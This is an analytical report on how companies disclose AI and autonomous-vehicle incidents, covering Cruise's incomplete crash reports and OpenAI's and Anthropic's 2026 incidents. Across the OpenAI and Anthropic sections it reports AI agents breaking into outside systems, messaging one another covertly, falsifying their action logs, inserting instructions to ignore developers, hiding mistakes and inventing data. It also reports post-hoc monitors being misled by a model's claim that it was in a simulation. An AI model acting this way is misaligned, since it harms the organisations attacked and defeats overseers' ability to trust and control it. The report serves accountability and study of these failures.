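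A reader can infer little from a warning that nearly every company gives. According to earlier research reviewed in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), companies' warnings about cyber risk used to be associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure. A generic warning can also mislead if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened to the company. Chincholikar and Chawla did not check whether the warnings came before the incidents, so their figures do not show how often this occurred.

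Allmendinger and colleagues compared company filings from before and after each of 1,901 incidents drawn from three databases. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The gap was widest for harm to society at large. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings covered. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which no filing covered. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, which agrees with the smaller study, although the two studies draw partly on the same database.

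They conclude that filings cover the risks companies face but not the harm other people bear. One remedy they discuss is requiring companies to disclose harm to others even when it costs the company nothing. Another is for public authorities to hold companies accountable for such harm, which would make it expensive enough to matter to investors.

Chincholikar and Chawla call the 300 incidents without a substantive disclosure a "disclosure shadow". They conclude that investors cannot reconstruct the public record of AI incidents from filings, but that this does not show that any company withheld information or broke the law. They are right, because all 307 incidents were already public, and a company could hardly hide one by leaving it out of its filings. But if a known incident has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a filing, a filing that mentions no incidents is almost no evidence that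 none occurred.

### How the incident databases are compiled

Both studies of filings use databases that rely on the press. Editors of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository, select and write up incidents themselves, largely from published reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes the monitor as mostly automated. The monitor supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. They first had to check whether any harm had occurred in the incidents it reported and merge reports that duplicated incidents in the other two databases.

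An incident usually gets into these databases only if it attracts publicity. Chincholikar and Chawla point out that the databases do not systematically include a company's internal failures or those it resolves without a public report. Even a published incident may not help in judging a developer, since 398 of the 1,389 incidents in their initial set named no identifiable company. A company's fame probably affects its count too. Alphabet had 86 incidents in their sample and Apple had 9, but Alphabet runs more AI products that journalists write about, so these figures should not be read as a safety ranking.

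The selection also limits what the filings can show about concealment. If a company successfully hides an incident, it is missing from both the database and the filings, so neither study would count it as an omission. The hospital investigators had less of this problem because staff write medical records to treat patients, whether or not anybody files an incident report. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is its logs. Outside reviewers could draw a random sample of them, count the incidents, and only then ask which ones the developer had found and which it had published.

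## Cruise in 2023: a developer that withheld facts from regulators

Companies that leave AI incidents out of their financial filings usually have no duty to include them. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, had to report its crashes. It reported the worst one on time but left out that its car had dragged a woman along the street.

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian at a junction in central San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and steered the car out of traffic, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

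Three weeks later Cruise and General Motors hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's findings and filed them with a state regulator. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of General Motors' own. Their account of who knew what is credible because much of it embarrasses the clients who paid for it, but their view of Cruise's intentions is more favorable to those clients and needs more checking.

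### What Cruise knew

In the first hours, Cruise's managers worried mostly about news stories that blamed their car for the accident and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had video that proved these stories wrong.

At 3.45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that the car had moved again with the woman underneath, and posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6.45. By then employees also had a link to a 45-second video of the dragging from the car's cameras.

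Cruise therefore knew the central fact before it briefed any regulator, although some of the people who gave the briefings said they did not know it. The team preparing to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, did know. According to notes of their meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but decided to play the full video and wait for questions, reasoning that the video would make the facts clear without explanation.

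### What Cruise told regulators and the press

Cruise's staff spoke to all of these audiences on 3 October.

| Audience | What Cruise's staff conveyed that day | When Cruise supplied or showed the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A summary without the dragging, and a video that cut out before it | That afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | A summary without the dragging, and a video whose length is in dispute | 13 October |
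| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times, and answers to questions about the second movement | At the meeting |
| The press | A statement that the car had stopped immediately, and a clip without the dragging | Never |

The meeting with the city departments shows that the plan could work. The video played properly, officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman under it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of those staff were seeing the full video for the first time, and one of them compared the moment the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning".

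The connection was poor at the other meetings, and nobody from Cruise described what the regulators might have missed. After the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer who had attended told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, so at least one lawyer knew that NHTSA had not seen the dragging.

The DMV insists that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played the full video, one disagreed, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video. Whichever version was shown, the firm found that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging.

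Cruise's treatment of the press is harder to excuse. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, which they believed at the time. After the 6.45 meeting, senior communications staff knew this was false, but the team kept giving the statement to reporters into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published it. The head of communications argued that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press, which might justify saying nothing but doesn't justify a false statement.

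### The written reports

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement signed in September 2024, sets out the reporting rules that applied. Companies covered by NHTSA's standing order on driverless and driver-assistance systems had to report certain crashes within one day of learning of them and update the report on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

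The paralegal who wrote Cruise's one-day report later said he had not known about the dragging. He sent the draft to the deputy general counsel who had called the second movement the biggest issue, and to the lawyer who had noticed the video cutting out. Among other changes, the reviewers replaced "launching" with "deflecting" in the description of how the Nissan threw the woman and removed a line about the car being undamaged, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2.37 p.m., about an hour after it had sent NHTSA the full video.

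The ten-day report looks more like carelessness. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news of the incident and of the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no" about her condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. He repeated the original narrative and wrote that there were no updates. No lawyer checked the report. Cruise did not add the dragging to its crash reports until 3 November, after General Motors pressed for a fuller account. It had described the dragging in a separate recall report to NHTSA the day before.

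Some employees told Quinn Emanuel they thought the form required only a description of the collision itself. The words "post-crash details" on the form are hard to miss, though an honest reader in a hurry could perhaps make that mistake.

### How the dragging came out

On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter told Cruise that Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had said the car dragged the woman 20 feet. The reporter asked to see the video. Cruise decided not to answer, and the next day *Forbes* published Peskin's account, apparently the first public report of the dragging. Cruise submitted its "no updates" report to NHTSA several days after that article.

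NHTSA learned of the dragging from the video Cruise had sent it. The DMV heard about it from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. The omission came out because Cruise had given some officials more information than others, and the officials talked to one another.

An attentive outsider could have found it sooner. On the morning of 3 October another Cruise engineer warned colleagues that people without technical training could work out what had happened just by comparing footage from before the car hit the woman with a bystander's video of where it finally stopped. From 6 October any newspaper reader could also see that Peskin's account contradicted Cruise's. NHTSA had the clearest contradiction, because its own files contained both a video of the dragging and a written report that left it out.

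Cruise had reported the crash, and the warning signs were disagreements between its account and other evidence. Such a disagreement can be far stronger evidence than an empty record. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 crash reports omit the central fact. Outside video or witnesses contradict 30 of those 50, and also 19 of the 950 complete reports, because witnesses make mistakes. A contradiction then raises the probability of a serious omission from 5% to 61% (30 in 49). In the earlier example of developers' quarterly records, an empty record raised the probability of concealment only from 2% to 2.1%.

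A contradiction is less informative about motive. The paralegal's ignorance and a lawyer's deliberate silence would have produced the same written report.

### Findings on intent

The California DMV issued its *Order of Suspension* (2023) on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement. The DMV did not find that Cruise meant to deceive it.

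In December 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. The ruling accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days and of publishing a misleading blog post, in which the company claimed to have shared information proactively. The commission's rules prohibit misleading it even unintentionally, so the ruling did not need to settle whether Cruise had intended to.

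Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it should not pay the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 a day for 15 days, and Cruise eventually agreed, according to Claims Journal (2024). The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, as SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reported. The fullest public account was therefore the law firm's review, which Cruise had commissioned.

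Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm's best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and showed it to the city departments. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have given the proof to other officials who might pass it on. The team that briefed NHTSA had chosen the full video partly so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

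This is good evidence against an organised cover-up, but weaker evidence that nobody concealed anything. Several employees told Quinn Emanuel's lawyers, mostly at second hand, that colleagues had been relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. One recalled hearing "we dodged a bullet". The firm argued that relief afterwards does not prove an intention to deceive beforehand. That is true, but anyone who knew that the DMV had missed the dragging could have told it, so staying silent from then on was a choice.

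NHTSA asserted in the consent order that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to amend reports on four other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries. The order does not address whether Cruise intended to deceive NHTSA.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge and accepted responsibility, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

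Cruise's admission is stronger evidence than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion because it went against the company's interests. But a company facing a criminal charge has reasons to settle, and no court tested the evidence. The two findings also differ in scope, since the law firm considered everything Cruise told regulators and the criminal charge concerned a false record. The most defensible conclusion is that Cruise knowingly gave NHTSA an incomplete written report but had no company-wide plan to hide the accident. The main evidence that Cruise meant the omission to influence the investigation is its own admission.

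The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the woman $8 million, according to SFist, and lost its California business when the DMV suspended its permits. Cruise later shut down, and NHTSA closed a separate investigation into the cars' safety. Cruise's larger losses had several causes, including the danger the car had shown, so they can't be attributed to the omission alone.

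### Four features of proven concealment

Four features made the finding against Cruise sound:

1. **A clear duty.** NHTSA's form asked for post-crash details. Without that requirement, Cruise could have argued more plausibly that it had judged the dragging not reportable.
2. **Proven knowledge.** Dated messages and meeting notes show that lawyers who received the draft knew about the dragging. If only the paralegal's ignorance were on record, the omission would look like an honest mistake.
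3. **A specific omission.** Investigators could name the missing fact and show where it belonged in the report. A general complaint that Cruise was not transparent would have been much harder to prove or refute.
4. **An independent record.** The car's cameras had filmed the dragging automatically, and NHTSA had a copy that Cruise could not take back. Officials and bystanders had evidence of their own.

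The wartime lawyers who withheld evidence from the Supreme Court left the same four kinds of proof, though it took decades to find. In Cruise's case the proof survived and was found within months, so nobody needed to draw an adverse inference about what missing documents contained.

The second feature is the hardest for outsiders to establish, as a later case under the same NHTSA order shows. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The duty to report was clear and the dates on the reports showed the delay, but outsiders could not tell from those dates when anyone at Tesla learned of the crashes.

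If the fault kept crash data from reaching Tesla, the incidents went unnoticed until the data arrived, but if staff had the data and held it back, the company's explanation was false. NHTSA opened the audit to find out what caused the delays, how extensive they were and whether any reports were still missing, so opening it was not a finding of concealment. Tesla's server logs would be better evidence than the late reports, because they could show when the data on each crash arrived and who opened it. It would also help to know whether serious crashes took longer to report than minor ones, since a technical fault would be unlikely to delay the more embarrassing cases for longer.

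## OpenAI in 2026: the gap between event, discovery and disclosure

Some of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are easier to judge than Tesla's late crash reports, because there is better evidence of when OpenAI learned of them. The company published a dated account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and in November an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of correspondence about another break-in.

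The table gives four dates for each incident, all in 2026 unless marked otherwise. A long delay before discovery suggests weak monitoring, but a long delay after discovery needs another explanation.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by OpenAI | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to public file-hosting sites | October 2025 and January | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September |
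| Messages between agents in training | From 12 May | Late May | Unknown | August |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| German wiki | Unknown | Reportedly weeks before 4 September | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers |
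| US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Four other incidents in OpenAI's September reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during tests of their hacking ability. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

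OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the discovery to 19 July, when a security alert flagged odd activity in the company's systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI's technical report says the company told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. On this account, OpenAI said nothing before 19 July because it had not noticed the break-in.

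Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, complains that OpenAI took a week to realise what its models had done, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. The order of events is right, but OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, which suggests that it did not yet know its own models were responsible.

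OpenAI's quick admission is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. They would probably have identified OpenAI soon anyway, so OpenAI had little to lose by coming forward.

OpenAI's staff had also seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June responders traced another alert to a test in which agents were using an internal server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the activity that led to the break-in began the next day.

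OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Several employees had seen these events. That makes the events closer to the hospital events that staff saw but did not think of as reportable, although nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI considered reporting them at the time. There is little sign of concealment, since OpenAI itself published the embarrassing decision of 27 June, which outsiders had little chance of discovering.

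### What METR's inquiry added

On 21 July OpenAI gave only an outline of the break-in. That week Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI answered that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete. A few days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. Its silence about the details was therefore a delay in reporting, because it had promised a report and delivered it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things, and the European Union's AI Office later opened an investigation.

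OpenAI had also let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, send two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's report, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

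In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents succeeded in falsifying parts of the record of their actions. The falsifications were small and did not hide the attack. Cruise's investigators could trust the car's video because the car had no reason to edit it, but investigators who check an AI developer's records can't assume that an agent had no reason to edit its logs.

The inquiry is much less useful for establishing what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation process, so METR did not examine how staff handled the warnings in May or the alert on 19 July. The dates in the table therefore depend on OpenAI's own account.

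OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that, while editing, it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. That worry is a source of bias, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it. In OpenAI's favour, the visit was planned to last two days, but the company invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller data after they pointed out gaps.

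### The Medicare statistics portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses correspondence released in November to reconstruct what followed.

The public learned of the break-in 96 days after it happened, and the wait has three parts:

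- **54 days until OpenAI had a record of it.** The company's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and test runs.
- **29 days until OpenAI told the Australian government.** On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **13 days until the public heard.** Services Australia's staff opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in in New York on 23 September.

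The best explanation for the first delay is that OpenAI had not noticed the break-in. It could have discovered it before 12 August, which is only the latest possible date of discovery, but nothing released so far suggests that it did.

OpenAI says the 29-day delay occurred because it was waiting to finish its investigation. *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (Fischer and Presta, 2026), reports that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The report was delayed, and the delay was bad because Services Australia was running a portal without knowing about a flaw that OpenAI knew about.

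The email itself is the best evidence against concealment. It said that an OpenAI model had broken in, described what the model had reached, and offered a briefing. It also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. No outsider seems to have discovered the break-in first. Still, OpenAI sent the email six days after outside researchers had exposed another incident that the company had not disclosed, and embarrassment over that may have led it to send the email sooner.

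The choice of inbox looks more like poor judgement than an attempt to hide the message. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software normally write to the address its owner provides, and OpenAI's staff may have done the same. If so, they treated a break-in by their own company's model as a routine report of a flaw in someone else's software.

The government also kept quiet about the break-in during the last 13 days, and the released messages show its staff worrying that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. On 16 September, in the middle of this period, OpenAI published reports on six other incidents but left out the portal break-in, which it had known about for at least five weeks. It had a decent reason, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before, but the six reports were still not a full list of the incidents OpenAI knew about.

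Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the break-in (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). On 28 September the company apologised and conceded that "we also should have handled our response better" (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Albanese then said the company had been constructive and open with the government since the break-in became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, went to Sydney to answer a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was absent.

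### The German wiki

The incident that outsiders exposed on 4 September is the hardest to explain innocently. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

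Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays that report and OpenAI's reply that its lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI didn't say in that reply whether anyone had discouraged publication.

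OpenAI's defence is that it had treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from its developers' intentions, as a research subject. It saw the wiki as a research finding, whereas Hugging Face had suffered a security breach. The Next Web accepts that the distinction is real. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already provided for reporting "critical safety incidents" to outsiders, and staff could honestly have thought that messages on a dormant wiki fell well short of that.

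OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. This explanation is less convincing, because OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. However, the wiki posts were probably not serious enough to qualify.

The timing is more troubling because, if Reuters is right, OpenAI's leaders probably knew about the wiki when the company published its technical report on 26 August. That report was largely about agents leaving messages for one another where they should not have, and the wiki was another example. The report left it out, which spared OpenAI a second scandal in the same week.

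So OpenAI probably chose to stay silent, and the remaining question is why. A sincere belief that the episode was only of research interest would explain the silence about as well as a wish to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI also had no duty to disclose as clear as the one NHTSA's form imposed on Cruise. The wiki's owner had a good claim to know, but it is unknown whether OpenAI told the owner. On this evidence, OpenAI knew about the incident and withheld it, and concealment is plausible but unproven. Messages in which OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to publish would largely settle the question.

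OpenAI and Transluce both reported on the US government websites in September. The discovery dates are unknown, so we can't tell which explanation of OpenAI's earlier silence is right.

### The six incidents of 16 September

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, summarise what OpenAI published on 16 September:

- A model from the Astra family, which OpenAI had not yet released, wrote instructions to ignore its developers' messages into 27 summaries of its own work.
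- Models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- A model looked for access keys that other people had exposed, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public sites without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026.
- Agents exchanged requests and answers through an internal server during training.
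- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites despite instructions to use only local files.

The exchange of answers through an internal server appears to be the message board that began in May, which OpenAI had already described in August.

*Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says OpenAI had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but the first upload was in October, 11 months before publication. If "observed" means "noticed", OpenAI didn't notice the October upload until at least the middle of March, and then knew about it for up to six months before publishing. If OpenAI was just imprecise about the dates, it may have known since October.

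Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked the controls to catch such incidents and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Both accounts imply that OpenAI was slow to notice, which fits the small share of samples its monitors covered in two of the cases. But Chen also said the industry had no explicit standards for disclosure, which explains why OpenAI was silent about incidents it had noticed.

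Most likely, nobody had noticed some of the six incidents, and staff knew of the others but saw no need to publish them. There is no evidence of concealment. None of the six did much visible harm, and OpenAI published several that outsiders would have struggled to find. But it did so under pressure, having promised new reporting rules the day after the wiki story broke.

### Good and bad reasons for delay

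A developer can have good reasons to delay disclosure. Publishing a flaw before the software's owner has fixed it shows other attackers where to look, so OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says the company usually publishes flaws in other people's software only after the vendor or maintainer has agreed. A police investigation or a contract may also restrict what a company can reveal.

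Early accounts are often wrong, too. Until their third visit to OpenAI, METR's investigators misunderstood a name that recurred throughout the agents' messages. If they had published after the first visit, they would have described part of the agents' organisation incorrectly. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

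These reasons can justify withholding details, and sometimes delaying any public disclosure, but they rarely justify keeping the event from the victim. The unfixed flaw in the Medicare portal was a reason to tell Services Australia sooner, because only Services Australia could fix it. A company can also say something useful before it finishes investigating. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended, before knowing who was behind it.

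### The disclosure procedure

Under the procedure OpenAI announced on 16 September, any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment. Safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

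OpenAI says it will favour transparency even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. It may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal duties and agreements about disclosing flaws can delay the details. If reviewers decide against publishing a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders. According to Reuters, senior leaders knew about the wiki and kept it hidden, so appealing to them is a weak safeguard.

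Under the exception for third parties, OpenAI's most serious known incidents would probably have had no firm deadline for publication. If the procedure had existed in August, the Medicare break-in would probably have gone on the longest track because it involved a third party. The same is true of the Hugging Face incident and perhaps the wiki one. If the break-in had instead been treated as a minor investigation, with the clock starting on the day OpenAI's security team is known to have documented it, publication would have followed by 28 August, nearly two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

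The short deadlines will mostly apply to misbehaviour that stays inside OpenAI's own systems. This is less of a weakness than it seems, because the public usually learns about a model that hides its mistakes in training only if the developer publishes it. If an agent attacks another company's servers, that company may discover the attack itself, as Hugging Face did.

Before OpenAI published the procedure, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits. He said the law should require disclosure, since American transparency laws did not cover events like the wiki. OpenAI can change or ignore its procedure without breaking those laws. But because the procedure is public, readers can hold the company to it, and if OpenAI misses a target, it can no longer say that it had no standard for reporting misalignment.

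### What silence means with a deadline

The procedure should make OpenAI's silence slightly more reassuring, but it won't uncover incidents that nobody notices, because it begins only when an employee flags a case. Suppose that, in the invented example of 100 developer-quarters, a procedure like OpenAI's leads developers to publish the 6 incidents they had judged not reportable and 2 of the 4 delayed ones. That leaves 86 silent quarters, 26 of which contain an incident. The chance that a silent quarter contains an incident falls from 36% to 30%, while the chance that it contains a concealed one rises from 2.1% to 2.3%.

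The deadline matters much more if evidence later emerges that OpenAI knew of an incident and published nothing. In the original example, developers had concealed 14% of the incidents they knew of but had not published. With the procedure, only 6 incidents are known but unpublished, and 2 of those (33%) are concealed. A belief that the incident wasn't worth reporting is now a less likely explanation for the silence. The share would probably be higher for incidents that stayed inside OpenAI, where the exception for third parties does not apply.

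It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept to its targets since September. To check a published report against them, readers would need to know when an employee flagged the incident, when reviewers chose a track, and when the report was published. Those dates would still not reveal cases that employees noticed but never flagged, such as a message board that on-call staff decided was no reason to stop a test.

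## Anthropic in 2026: incidents discovered after the fact

OpenAI's on-call staff saw their agents' message board and let the test continue. Anthropic says nobody there noticed its most serious known incidents of 2026 when they happened. Its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and the evidence stayed in the logs for months before anyone looked for it.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by Anthropic | Notice to those affected | Publication | Time undetected |
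|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during hacking tests | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| A fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Six to eight months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days |

### Four break-ins in old logs

Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular,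 the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. In six of the runs, models got into the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the search and found all three incidents on the second. It notified the victims the following Monday, but was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report.

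The figure of 141,006 makes the search sound more complete than it was. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch of runs that the search had missed, and one of those runs contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic said it had relied on AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. That search found three of the four known break-ins, or 75%, and the true share is lower if others remain undiscovered.

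Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing of similar or greater severity. This is fairly good evidence that the search would have caught other such incidents, since a search that caught only half of them would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. But the people who designed the search already knew about the four, which made them easier to find than a fifth that nobody knew about.

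AI reviewers can also be misled. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, and those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the break-in that worries the company most. In that run, the model kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this as true. Separate monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

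The September report also withdrew part of the July one. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been reckless. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The first account was more flattering, but Anthropic corrected it within six weeks, so it looks more like a hasty judgement than an attempt to misdescribe the incidents.

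### Whether Anthropic already knew

Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, found it suspicious that Anthropic had revealed a three-month-old incident only after OpenAI revealed its own. In a post quoted in Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, he wrote that "something smells off". Anthropic maintains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look for incidents.

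The timing of the disclosure fits both explanations. A company that knew nothing in April would have had good reason to search its logs after OpenAI's announcement, but that week would also have been a convenient time to disclose a break-in hidden since April, because attention was on OpenAI.

What the victims knew is better evidence. Neither of the two that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent about at least two of its three incidents without anyone finding out. OpenAI's victim, by contrast, had already called the police and had the name of an OpenAI server. It would be strange for Anthropic to hide the incidents successfully for three months and then tell the victims, so concealment before July is unlikely, though all the dates come from Anthropic. Records of who had opened those transcripts, or received an alert about them,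 would settle the question. METR could ask for these records, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

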